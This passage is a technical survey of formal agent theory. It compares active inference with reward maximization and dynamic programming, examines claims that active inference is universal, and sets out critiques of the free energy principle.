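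Belief-like memory, knowledge of the effects of actions, and informational modularity therefore follow from one inequality combined with different sets of tasks, so competence in general does not imply all three. As Nayebi writes, different diagnostics select for different structure. These structures do not include the full causal models of Richens and Everitt, because transition probabilities cannot always show how features of the same state affect one another.

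The premise of his results for partly observed environments is also close to the conclusion, because an agent that bets correctly on what it will observe is already making predictions. The theorems are more informative about how much memory these predictions require than about whether ordinary tasks, such as driving or writing software, require them. Like the theorems of Richens and his coauthors, they assume an agent that performs well and do not show that evolution or any training method will produce one.

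### Descriptive agent theory

Kosoy places selection theorems within a problem of her own, descriptive agent theory, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists last among five key problems in understanding AIXI-like agents. AIXI describes what an ideal agent would do with a given utility function. Real agents are not ideal, and Kosoy wants a theory that can identify which systems are agents, and what kind, without assuming a particular utility function. She mentions Wentworth's selection theorems programme as related work on agents that form by accident, through evolution or inside a system trained for another purpose.

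Kosoy starts from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed. It scores a policy by its expected utility under AIXI's prior, which favours simpler environments, so AIXI gets the highest score. She identifies two faults. The score depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and no useful theorem limits how much changing the language can alter it. The score also depends on the utility function, and a policy that is poor under one may be excellent under another.

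Wentworth's and Kosoy's headings overlap, but neither contains the other. He counts coherence theorems as selection theorems, while she treats them as evidence for expected utility and puts selection theorems under a different problem. Neither classification shows that one theory follows from the other. Wentworth wants to predict which agents a process will produce, while Kosoy wants to recognize an agent and its goals in an existing system.

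The recent theorems do not answer Kosoy's question either. As Richens and colleagues point out, planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from an environment and a policy, and their own method finds the environment from a policy and its goals. Their method works because the experimenter chooses the goals and gives them to the agent. In descriptive agent theory, the observer is trying to discover the goal, and the system might not accept instructions.

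## Active inference and reward maximization

Active inference can reproduce the choices of a reward-maximizing planner if the agent's preferences come from the rewards and the agent gives those preferences enough weight. For decisions with several steps, this is true in general only of a newer, recursive version of the theory called sophisticated inference. The proofs cover only planning in a known environment, and not learning, which is the main concern of reinforcement learning.

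### Expected free energy

Active inference grew out of the free energy principle, a theory of brain function associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An active inference agent has a model of its environment and a probability distribution $C$, which gives higher probability to states the agent prefers. The agent fits its beliefs about hidden states to its observations by minimizing variational free energy, and chooses actions by minimizing expected free energy.

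Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between dynamic programming and active inference*, start with fully observed problems. Let $\vec a$ be a plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions, and let $Q(\vec s\mid\vec a)$ be the agent's prediction of the states that will follow. The expected free energy of the plan is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones:

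$$G(\vec a)=D_{KL}\bigl[Q(\vec s\mid\vec a)\,\|\,C(\vec s)\bigr]=\sum_{\vec s}Q(\vec s\mid\vec a)\,\ln\frac{Q(\vec s\mid\vec a)}{C(\vec s)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's predicted outcomes from its target distribution $C$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose $C$ gives a warm room a probability of 0.8 and a cold room 0.2. A heater always warms the room on its high setting and does so 80 per cent of the time on its low setting. The low setting gives a divergence of 0 and the high setting gives $\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22. The agent chooses the low setting, although it prefers a warm room, because it tries to match the target distribution rather than reach the best state as often as possible.

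In partly observed problems, expected free energy has a second term:

$$G(\vec a)=\underbrace{D_{KL}\bigl[Q(\vec s\mid\vec a)\,\|\,C(\vec s)\bigr]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\bigl[H[P(\vec o\mid\vec s)]\bigr]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here $\vec o$ stands for future observations and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the outcome is certain and $\ln n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. A reliable thermometer adds no ambiguity, while a broken one that shows one of two readings with equal probability adds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, at each step.

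Researchers have proposed several definitions of expected free energy, not all of them equivalent. According to *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024), the most common one attaches preferences to observations instead of states. An agent that minimizes it maximizes the sum of how strongly it prefers the observations it expects and how much it expects them to change its beliefs (the information gain).

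### Turning rewards into preferences

To compare this agent with a reward maximizer, Da Costa and colleagues build its preferences from the reward function $R$:

$$C_\beta(s)=\frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\beta R(s')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly reward counts. If one state's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, $C_\beta$ makes it 1.6 times as probable when $\beta$ is 5, 2.7 times when $\beta$ is 10, and about 22,000 times when $\beta$ is 100. For a sequence of states, the rewards add up and the probabilities multiply. The rule uses only the description of the problem, so one can apply it without first solving the problem.

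Putting $C_\beta$ into the formula for fully observed problems gives

$$G(\vec a)=-H\bigl[Q(\vec s\mid\vec a)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[R(\vec s)]+\text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every plan, so the agent favors plans with high expected reward and unpredictable future states. As $\beta$ grows, the reward term outweighs the entropy term. According to Lemma 14 of the paper, any plan that minimizes expected free energy in the limit also maximizes expected reward. If several plans tie on expected reward, the agent takes the one with the most entropy.

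For example, suppose action A always leads to a state with a reward of 1. Action B leads to one of two other states, each with a reward of 0.9, and the two are equally likely. Leaving out the constant, A scores $-\beta$ and B scores $-\ln 2-0.9\beta$. The lower score wins, so the agent chooses B until $\beta$ exceeds $\ln 2/0.1$, or about 6.93. If these are the only three states, the full scores are:

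| $\beta$ | $C_\beta$ for A's state | $C_\beta$ for each of B's states | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.60 | B |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.86 | A |

The choice changes at the point where A's state becomes twice as probable under $C_\beta$ as each of B's.

Any single problem of this kind has finitely many plans, so a finite $\beta$ is enough for it, but no one value works for all problems. For example, if B's states were worth 0.99, the threshold would rise to about 69.3. Reward maximization is therefore a limiting case of active inference rather than a special case.

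The match also fails when actions have equal expected reward. If B's states were worth 1 each, a reward maximizer would be indifferent between the actions, while the active inference agent would choose B at every value of $\beta$. In the limit, the agent makes only optimal choices, but it never makes some of the optimal choices available. Da Costa and colleagues describe the preference for entropy as keeping options open, but this does not fit the example, because chance decides between B's two states and the agent has no further decision to make.

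### The standard scheme and one-step problems

In the standard form of active inference, the agent weights each plan by $e^{-G}$. It adds up the weights of all the plans that begin with the same action, takes the action with the highest total, and plans again at the next step. Under Theorem 15, this scheme is Bellman optimal as $\beta$ goes to infinity if the problem has a single decision and known transition probabilities. Bellman optimal means that the agent obtains the highest expected future reward from every state at every time. The proof applies Lemma 14 directly, because a plan with one step is just an action.

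The standard scheme can fail when there are two decisions. Suppose the agent can take a safe path worth 0.6, or watch a coin toss and then call heads or tails, earning 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 if not. The second path is worth 1 because the agent sees the coin before it calls. But a fixed plan must specify the call in advance, so "watch, then call heads" and "watch, then call tails" each have an expected reward of 0.5. For large $\beta$, the best fixed plans dominate the totals, so the agent takes the safe path and gives up 0.4.

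Backward induction avoids this mistake. It begins with the last decision and finds the best action in every state the agent might then be in. It then moves back one step and values each action on the assumption that the agent will choose well afterwards. After heads the best call is heads, and after tails it is tails, so both states are worth 1. Watching the coin is therefore worth 1 as well. Writing $V_t(s)$ for the value of being in state $s$ at time $t$, the calculation is

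$$V_t(s)=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[R(s')+V_{t+1}(s')\bigr]$$

This is the basic method of dynamic programming, which many reinforcement learning algorithms approximate.

In longer problems, the standard scheme fails when the best later action depends on an earlier event that the agent cannot predict. If the result of every action is certain, a fixed plan can do as well as any policy, because the agent can foresee everything that will happen.

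### Sophisticated inference

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, developed a recursive form of expected free energy. The agent no longer considers only what would happen if it acted in a certain way. It asks "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that", and scores the action by what it would choose to do next, given those beliefs. In a fully observed problem, the score is

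$$G(a\mid s)=D_{KL}\bigl[P(s'\mid s,a)\,\|\,C_\beta(s')\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\min_{a'}G(a'\mid s')\Bigr]$$

with the second term left out at the last step. In the coin game, the agent now expects to call whatever it sees, so it values the coin path at the full reward of 1.

Theorem 16 states that, as $\beta$ goes to infinity, this scheme coincides with backward induction and is Bellman optimal for any finite number of steps. A change of notation makes the reason clear. Let $W_t(s)$ be the lowest expected free energy available in state $s$ at time $t$, divided by $-\beta$. Up to a constant that does not affect any choice,

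$$W_t(s)=\max_a\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[R(s')+W_{t+1}(s')\bigr]+\tfrac{1}{\beta}H[P(s'\mid s,a)]\Bigr\}$$

This is the equation for backward induction with an added entropy term that vanishes as $\beta$ grows. The theorem is correct, but it is unsurprising that the recursive scheme contains backward induction, because the scheme already works backwards in the same way.

In the same equation, the entropy term depends only on the current state and action, so it can count as part of the reward. At every value of $\beta$, the recursive agent then does ordinary dynamic programming, with the expected value of $R$ plus $H/\beta$ as the reward for each action. In fully observed problems, sophisticated inference is therefore a special case of dynamic programming, which is itself a limiting case of sophisticated inference.

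The reverse translation needs a broader kind of reward when the agent cannot see the state. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), for example, the recursive score for each step combines the desirability of the next observation with its information gain, which depends on what the agent already believes. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) adapts the recursive agent to ρ-POMDPs, a class of problems in decision theory in which rewards may depend on beliefs.

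*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) also finds that active inference needs something extra to plan properly. The paper rewrites the minimization of expected free energy as ordinary variational inference with correction terms. Some of these terms make the agent seek information. Another, the planning correction, turns inference about what will happen into the optimization of a policy. In three grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, the complete method outperformed versions that lacked either kind of correction.

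Exact recursive planning takes a lot of computation if the agent searches forward through every possibility. With four actions and two possible observations after each, a search ten steps deep has about a billion endings. The agent can save time by abandoning branches that begin with an improbable action. But *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) warns that this may not give an optimal result, because the agent can miss preferred observations deeper in the tree. The paper compares the forward search with a dynamic programming version, which works backwards from the last step. In a fully observed problem with 20 states, four actions and ten steps, the backward method requires only 800 scores.

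### Two versions of the claim

In the abstract of an early version of their paper, Da Costa and colleagues wrote that "dynamic programming is a limiting case of active inference" on partly observed problems with a finite horizon. In the more precise abstract of the published version, *Reward maximization through discrete active inference*, they limited the result for the standard scheme to a planning horizon of one step and claimed optimality over longer finite horizons only for the recursive scheme.

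The mathematics had changed much less than the abstract. The early version already showed that the standard scheme was optimal for one step, explained why it fell short after that, and used the recursive scheme for longer problems. Its abstract was therefore right if "active inference" includes sophisticated inference, which was new that year, but it would have misled readers who took the phrase to mean the scheme most researchers were using.

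Friston and colleagues make a broader claim in the abstract of *Sophisticated Inference*, where they list reinforcement learning among the "special and important cases" that can be derived from active inference. Theorem 16 supports a narrower claim. It recovers reward maximization only as $\beta$ goes to infinity, and only for planning with a known model. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have no model of the environment and learn the values of actions directly from experience, whereas every active inference agent has a model.

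### What the theorems assume

Apart from the limit in $\beta$, the results depend on four conditions:

- The agent knows the probability of every transition between states.
- It knows the reward of every state.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and the problem ends after a fixed number of steps.
- If the problem is partly observed, the agent's beliefs about the current state are exactly those that Bayes' rule gives.

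The first two conditions exclude learning. Da Costa and colleagues explain that an active inference agent could learn in their setting by starting with a prior over the unknown probabilities and updating it by counting what it observes. It can treat reward as one more kind of observation. But they caution that in partly observed environments nobody can guarantee that the agent will learn the true probabilities. If it misjudges which state it is in, it attributes its observations to the wrong state. Their theorems therefore provide nothing like the regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents.

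The third condition is less restrictive than it looks. Da Costa and colleagues note that active inference may not solve infinite-horizon problems, since the agent plans only a finite number of steps ahead. But if the agent discounts later rewards, it loses little by ignoring the distant future. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the discounted return defined earlier, everything after the first $T$ steps adds at most $\gamma^T$ to the return. For $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 steps, that is about 0.005. The state only has to include the step number, so that the reward can shrink with time.

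The fourth condition matters in practice. For partly observed problems, Da Costa and colleagues prove a counterpart of Lemma 14, in which the agent breaks ties by choosing plans that combine high entropy of future states with low ambiguity. They conclude that the recursive scheme is also optimal for these problems if the agent estimates the state exactly. But Friston and colleagues' algorithm generally uses approximate inference to save computation, so its reward depends on how accurate the approximation is.

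### What happens at a finite β

A real agent has some finite value of $\beta$. For the recursive scheme in a fully observed problem, the loss is easy to bound. The agent maximizes expected reward plus entropy divided by $\beta$. The total entropy over $T$ steps with $|S|$ states can never exceed $T\ln|S|$, so the most expected reward that the agent would give up for it is

$$\frac{T\ln|S|}{\beta}$$

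With ten steps, 20 states and a $\beta$ of 100, this is about 0.3. The bound assumes that the agent expects to take the best-scoring action at every later step. In some versions of the scheme, the agent instead expects to choose at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. In the coin game, such an agent expects to call correctly with probability 0.88 when $\beta$ is 2 and 0.99 when $\beta$ is 5.

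The standard scheme has no bound of this kind, because its loss in the coin game remains 0.4 however large $\beta$ becomes. A smaller $\beta$, which gives reward less weight, can reduce this loss. Watching the coin adds $\ln 2$ of entropy to the plan. If both paths offer the same number of second moves, the agent watches when $0.5+\ln 2/\beta > 0.6$, or $\beta < 6.93$. It then plans again with one decision left and chooses correctly.

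This success depends on luck. Consider a second version of the game in which either call earns 0.5 whatever the coin shows. The coin is now useless, but watching it adds the same entropy. The average reward that each agent actually earns is:

| Agent | Useful coin, $\beta=5$ | Useful coin, $\beta=10$ | Useless coin, $\beta=5$ | Useless coin, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard active inference | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
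| Sophisticated inference | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Backward induction | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The entropy bonus attracts the standard agent to the coin whether or not the coin is useful. The recursive agent already values a useful coin without the bonus, so adding the bonus can only make its choices worse.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms also reward entropy. Da Costa and colleagues mention Soft Actor-Critic, which maximizes expected reward together with the randomness of the agent's own actions. It outperformed other leading methods on continuous control tasks when its developers introduced it, so departing from pure reward maximization during training can lead to more reward in the end. But Soft Actor-Critic learns in an unknown environment, while the agents in the table already know how the game works.

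### Whether avoiding ambiguity is an advantage

In partly observed problems, a finite $\beta$ also leaves the ambiguity term in place. Suppose an agent with one decision left can choose between two states and is certain to reach the one it chooses. One has a reward of 1, but the agent's only instrument shows one of two readings at random there. The other has a reward of 0.95, and the instrument is reliable there. The first option scores $-\beta+\ln 2$ and the second $-0.95\beta$, so whenever $\beta$ is below about 13.9, the agent gives up 0.05 of reward for a clear reading that it can't use.

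Da Costa and colleagues regard the tendency to seek information as a strength of active inference. Reinforcement learning algorithms often explore by acting at random or by adding an ad hoc bonus for information. In active inference, the same quantity governs both exploration and the pursuit of goals. Da Costa and colleagues cite experiments by Noor Sajid and others in FrozenLake, a small navigation benchmark, where active inference matched reinforcement learning agents in a fixed environment and did better in a changing one.

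Wei points out that reward maximization does not lack exploration in the first place. The Bayes optimal policy for a partly observed problem, which maximizes expected reward while anticipating what it will learn, gathers information exactly when the information is worth its cost. He treats the agent's beliefs as the states of a new decision process, which allows him to compare four planners:

| Planner | Anticipates learning from later observations | Maximizes |
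|---|---|---|
| Bayes optimal | Yes | Reward |
| Naive | No | Reward |
| Standard active inference | No | Reward plus information gain |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Reward plus information gain |

The naive planner undervalues information because it plans as if it will never learn anything. Wei argues that the information bonus in standard active inference makes up for some of this error, as it does in the game with the useful coin. His main theorem gives an upper limit on how much less reward each planner collects than the Bayes optimal one. Let $I$ be the average information gain per step under the optimal policy, $R_{\max}$ the largest size of a reward, and $K$ a limit on how much more often the other planners visit any situation than the optimal one does. Apart from a term that both limits share, the limit for the naive planner is

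$$\frac{(K+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I$$

and the limit for standard active inference is lower by $(K+1)I/(1-\gamma)$.

This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a smaller upper limit on the loss does not prove that the loss itself is smaller. The limits are also very loose. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=3$, $I=2$ and $K$ at its smallest possible value of 1, the limits are 1,080 and 1,040, but no two policies can differ by more than 60 in total discounted reward. Wei acknowledges that the limits are conservative.

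The theorem also assumes an information gain of at least 2 at every step. An observation with $n$ possible values can provide at most $\ln n$, so the agent must always have at least eight possible observations. A coin toss, for example, provides too little information, at 0.69. The theorem further assumes that rewards are large enough to keep information from distracting the agent from its task, which is the danger a critic of the bonus would raise.

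Wei does not describe sophisticated inference as an approximation to the Bayes optimal policy. Sophisticated inference already anticipates what the agent will learn, so its information bonus counts the value of information a second time. When preferences come from $C_\beta$, the bonus has weight $1/\beta$. He concludes that an agent with a low $\beta$ may be "distracted", depending on the environment. The designer has to choose a $\beta$ high enough for the rewards at stake, which reduces the appeal of a theory that was supposed to balance exploration and reward automatically.

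Supporters of active inference can reply that reward is not the only standard. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes behaviour that minimizes expected free energy as Bayes optimal in the senses of both decision theory and optimal experimental design, which seeks the most informative observations. An agent sent to map an unknown building might reasonably value information for its own sake. But supporters who reply this way concede that the agent has a different goal from a reward maximizer. If reward is the standard and the agent can plan exactly, avoiding ambiguity is suboptimal except when it only breaks ties. It can help agents that plan with fixed sequences of actions, or that cannot calculate what their observations will be worth.

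The departure may also help active inference as a theory of how people behave. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore both randomly and deliberately, and that they keep their options open even when they are told to maximize reward. But people can earn more reward this way in the long run, so the behaviour does not show whether they value information for itself or only for the rewards it brings.

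## Whether every agent can be written as an active inference agent

We can write almost any agent as an active inference agent if we infer its preferences from its behaviour. Recasting agents this way rules out very little. Versions in which a designer fixes the preferences beforehand do rule out some behaviour, but they don't contain all their rivals. Researchers have also not agreed on one definition of expected free energy.

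### From "subsumes" to "universal"

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues wrote in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) that active inference "subsumes a number of established RL formalisms". Several probabilistic approaches to reinforcement learning minimize, roughly, the divergence of the observations a plan will produce from those the agent prefers. As evidence for their claim, Tschantz and colleagues prove that this divergence is never larger than the one they use, which also covers hidden states and unknown parameters.

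Minimizing an upper bound on a divergence can select a different plan from minimizing the divergence itself. If two plans have true divergences of 0.2 and 0.7 but upper bounds of 1.0 and 0.8, minimizing the bound selects the second plan, which is worse. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that not every objective in this family has the form they used, and that their quantity differs from expected free energy. Their experiments support the narrower claim that their algorithm explores well. In a task that gave no reward until a car reached its goal, the algorithm performed optimally after a single trial, while versions without its information bonus generally failed. They conclude that active inference is a "promising complement" to reinforcement learning.

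Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, go further and call active inference "universal". They claim that "it is theoretically possible to rewrite any RL algorithm" as active inference if the algorithm meets three assumptions:

- The agent and its environment evolve together as a random process, made up of external states $s$, observations $o$ and actions $a$.
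- The agent is "precise", which means that the complete course of external events determines what it observes and does.
- There are only countably many possible courses of events.

Precision requires only that a full record of the outside world, including the traces that actions leave, be enough to tell which actions the agent took. Nobody has to be able to predict the agent. The countability condition is stricter than the paper suggests. The paper gives countable time with finitely many states as an example, but even two states can form uncountably many infinite sequences, so in practice the interaction has to end.

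### How the rewriting works

Let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ a sequence of future actions. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a\mid h)=\frac{P(a\mid s,o,h)\,P(s,o\mid h)}{P(s,o\mid a,h)}$$

Splitting the denominator into $P(o\mid s,a,h)\,P(s\mid a,h)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln P(a\mid h)=\ln P(s\mid a,h)-\ln P(s,o\mid h)+\ln P(o\mid s,a,h)-\ln P(a\mid s,o,h)$$

For a precise agent, $s$ determines both $o$ and $a$. The last two probabilities are therefore 1 and their logarithms are 0. Averaging over the events that could follow $a$ leaves

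$$-\ln P(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln P(s\mid a,h)-\ln P(s,o\mid h)\bigr]$$

The right side has the form of an expected free energy if $P(s\mid a,h)$ stands for the agent's predictions and $P(s,o\mid h)$ for its preferences. The agent is then more likely to take actions with lower expected free energy.

The algebra is correct, but the claim depends mostly on what "preferences" means. $P(s,o\mid h)$ is the probability of a course of events, given how the agent behaves. Suppose a dog goes left at a fork three times in four and leaves paw prints on whichever path it takes. Its "preferences" give prints on the left path a probability of 0.75 and prints on the right path 0.25. Going left has an expected free energy of $-\ln 0.75$, or about 0.29, and going right has $-\ln 0.25$, or about 1.39. Converting these back into probabilities gives the original 0.75 and 0.25. If wasps stung the dog every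 time it went left, and it kept going left just as often, being stung would still count as its preferred outcome.

### What the rewriting rules out

The recipe needs the agent's policy as an input, as does constructing a utility function that makes any policy optimal. The recipe excludes only agents that break its assumptions, such as one whose random choices leave no trace in the outside world. Even that agent may qualify if its surroundings are described in more detail, and Da Costa and colleagues simply assume that a sufficiently detailed description exists.

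The assumption of precision also removes part of what distinguishes active inference from other theories, because ambiguity is always zero if the external states determine the observations. The theorem therefore does not cover agents that avoid unreliable instruments, although the paper presents avoiding ambiguity as one of the two basic drives of agency.

If a designer chooses the preferences in advance, the theory has more content, but the theorem no longer applies to it. The heater agent that wanted a warm room 80 per cent of the time had an expected free energy of 0 for the low setting and 0.22 for the high one. If the theorem applied, the agent would choose these settings with probabilities of 1 and 0.8, which add up to 1.8 rather than 1. The theorem does not apply because one cannot tell from a warm room which setting the agent used.

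The paper also contains a translation in the opposite direction. In a T-shaped maze, one upper arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step. A cue at the bottom shows which is which, and the agent has two moves. The active inference agent checks the cue and then collects $1,000. Da Costa and colleagues compare it with a reward maximizer that considers only the next step, sees an expected reward of zero everywhere and moves at random. (A reward maximizer that planned both moves would never waste one by staying in the middle, since checking the cue and trying an arm are each worth $1,000 on average.)

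They then show that changing two rewards, to −$1 for staying in the middle and −$1,001 for the bad arm, makes the short-sighted reward maximizer behave exactly like the active inference agent. They advise against such tuning because there is no basis for choosing a penalty of $1,001 over one of $1,005. But rewriting a reinforcement learning agent as an active inference agent involves the same kind of tuning, with preferences adjusted instead of rewards.

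### Deleting a term and restricting a problem

Supporters also argue for generality by separating expected free energy into its terms. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues write in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) that several established methods "emerge as special cases". Omitting the information-seeking terms leaves KL control, which steers the predicted states toward a target distribution. Removing the risk term, they write, leaves Bayesian experimental design, which chooses the most informative observations. Da Costa and colleagues similarly identify one part of the formula with expected utility and another with information gain.

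But deleting a term changes the theory. A company that maximizes profit compares revenue minus cost. If one product brings in 10 and costs 8 while another brings in 6 and costs 1, the company makes the second. A company that ignores costs makes the first, so it is not a special case of a profit maximizer. The two companies agree in every case only if all the available products cost the same. In the same way, active inference contains another method as a special case only where the unwanted term is equal for every plan:

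| Method | When active inference makes the same choices |
|---|---|
| KL control | Every plan has the same ambiguity, as when the agent sees the state directly |
| Bayesian experimental design | The agent has preferences over observations and prefers all of them equally |
| Expected utility | The agent has preferences over observations, and every plan yields the same information |

The last condition is so restrictive that the main theorems about reward rely on the other approach, in which the weight on reward grows without limit.

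Deleting terms can also leave a method other than the intended one. De Vries and colleagues start from a version with preferences over states. After the deletion, what remains is ambiguity minus the information gained about unknown parameters. Suppose an agent can look at one of two coins. The first has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and the agent knows that the second has two heads. Looking at the first coin has an ambiguity and an information gain of $\ln 2$ each, for a total of 0. Looking at the second has no ambiguity and no information gain, so its total is also 0. The agent is therefore indifferent, while Bayesian experimental design, the intended method, always picks the first coin. The reduction does work for the version with preferences over observations.

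### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning has its own way of treating action as inference, called control as inference. The agent's model includes an extra variable for whether each step is optimal. A step with reward $r$, which must be at most 0, is optimal with probability $e^r$. The agent assumes that every step is optimal and infers its actions from that assumption. If two actions have rewards of 0 and −1 and are equally likely beforehand, the agent takes them with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

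In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) write both theories in the same notation and trace the main difference to how each one encodes value. Control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world and adds an optimality variable to it. Active inference instead biases the agent's prior so that the agent expects the observations it wants, which requires no additional variable.

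As a result, the agents explore differently. Active inference has an information-gain term, while control as inference has none and explores by randomizing its actions. Suppose the action with a reward of −1 also tells the agent which of two equally likely states it is in. Control as inference still takes it 27 per cent of the time. Active inference adds $\ln 2$ to the action's value, which raises the probability to about 42 per cent. In partly observed problems, control as inference also has a separate term for avoiding ambiguous observations. The form of active inference that Millidge and colleagues use has no such term, because the observations already have to represent the agent's goals.

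Neither active inference nor control as inference contains the other in general, but Millidge and colleagues find some exact matches. Active inference in fully observed problems is equivalent to KL control. If they move the bias from the prior to the likelihood (the probability of an observation given a state), active inference in partly observed problems has the same objective that control as inference has in fully observed ones. Both translations are useful, but the second requires changing the definition of active inference.

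### Four formulas for expected free energy

A claim that active inference contains another theory also depends on which expected free energy it uses. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, ask whether four common formulas follow from a single definition. They distinguish a forecast, which is what the agent expects under a plan, from a target, which is what it wants. Older papers sometimes blurred this distinction by using one symbol for both preferences and the model's own predictions. The four formulas are:

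1. The divergence of forecast from target *observations*, plus ambiguity.
2. Information gain and preference for the expected observations, both with a minus sign.
3. The divergence of forecast from target *states*, plus ambiguity.
4. The average negative log-probability of the forecast states and observations under the target, minus the entropy of the forecast states.

If observations have the same probabilities given each state in the forecast and the target, the first two formulas are equal and so are the last two, but the first two give only a lower bound on the last two. A definition based on the state version has a published justification and recovers two of the formulas. A definition based on the observation version yields all four, two of them only as upper bounds, but Champion and colleagues know of no rigorous justification for it.

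The shared probabilities also limit what an agent can want. Suppose a thermometer gives the correct reading, "warm" or "cold", 60 per cent of the time. It reads "warm" 60 per cent of the time if the room is always warm and 40 per cent of the time if the room is always cold, so the agent can only aim for between 40 and 60 per cent "warm" readings. An agent that wants to see "warm" 80 per cent of the time has no consistent target for the room, because the room would have to be warm with probability 2 and cold with probability −1.

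Champion and colleagues write that minimizing the upper bound also minimizes the expected free energy below it, although they later leave open whether the two versions lead to different behaviour. They can. Suppose the target is a warm room 90 per cent of the time, so the thermometer should read "warm" 58 per cent of the time. One plan always warms the room and another does so 75 per cent of the time:

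| Plan | Divergence over states | Divergence over observations |
|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 0.105 | 0.0008 |
| Warm 75% of the time | 0.092 | 0.0018 |

Ambiguity is the same for both plans. An agent using the state version therefore chooses the second plan, and one using the observation version chooses the first. A proof that one version contains a rival theory does not automatically extend to the other.

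All four formulas agree if observations reveal states without error. Friston and others had derived this agreement from physics for systems with almost no random fluctuations. But the ambiguity term is then redundant, as it is for the precise agents in the universality theorem. Friston's group keeps the term in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations. In noisier environments, where that behaviour would matter, the derivation no longer shows that the formulas agree.

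### Planning as ordinary inference

De Vries and colleagues put expected free energy inside a more general method. Variational inference is a standard technique for approximating Bayesian updating. It looks for a distribution $q$ that minimizes variational free energy, the quantity active inference already uses for perception. Their theorem extends this to planning by multiplying the agent's model by its preferences and three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

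- $\exp(H[q(s\mid a)])$ favours plans that lead to varied states.
- $\exp(-H[q(o\mid s)])$ favours states with predictable observations.
- $\exp(D_{KL}[q(\theta\mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid s)])$ favours observations that are informative about the parameters $\theta$.

With these factors, the variational free energy becomes

$$F[q]=\mathbb{E}_{q(a)}[G(a)]+\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln\frac{q(o,s,\theta,a)}{p(o,s,\theta,a)}\right]$$

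where $G(a)$ is the expected free energy of plan $a$ and the last term is the cost of departing from the original model $p$.

This theorem treats planning by expected free energy as one application of variational inference, which is much broader, whereas the usual claim is that active inference contains other ways of planning. De Vries and colleagues regard the theorem as support for the free energy principle rather than a reversal, because planning now follows from the same minimization as perception. They also hope to replace the hand-written searches of earlier methods, such as sophisticated inference, with local calculations that an agent can interrupt at any time.

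But these priors depend on $q$, the answer that inference is supposed to find, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts. Their logarithms also supply the terms that the theorem then recovers. The same algebra could add any other penalty. If we multiply the model by $e^{-n}$, where $n$ is the number of left turns in a plan, variational inference produces an agent that avoids turning left. The theorem is valuable if it leads to better algorithms, but it gives no independent reason to use expected free energy. It also doesn't reproduce the original planner exactly, because the last term in the formula can affect which plan the agent chooses.

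### The free energy principle and its critics

Much of the argument that every agent can be written as an active inference agent depends on the free energy principle. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) states this principle as the claim that systems which maintain their structure over time can, under suitable assumptions, "be described as if they minimize variational free energy". Because the description is only "as if", it can cover a bacterium as well as a brain.

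Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, calls the free energy principle "an unfalsifiable tautology" in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) and notes that its proponents accept this. He does not reject the principle for that reason, since every mathematical theorem is a tautology in the same sense, and physicists find it hard to do without Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries. He objects that he has never seen a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to understand with the principle than without it.

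Byrnes's test case is a thermostat, which active inference can describe as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. He asks what happens if the switch sticks, or if the heater comes on only when two thermostats call for heat. He expects these questions to be easy for anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback controller and hard for anyone who works from its "predictions". He also objects to calling a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer predictors in the same sense, because only the computer builds an explicit model that it can use for planning.

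*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) identifies technical problems in the mathematics of the principle's original formulation, and unacknowledged differences between that formulation and later ones. Gomez-Marin criticizes the principle's ambition in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, warning that a theory may explain nothing in practice if it tries to understand everything in principle.

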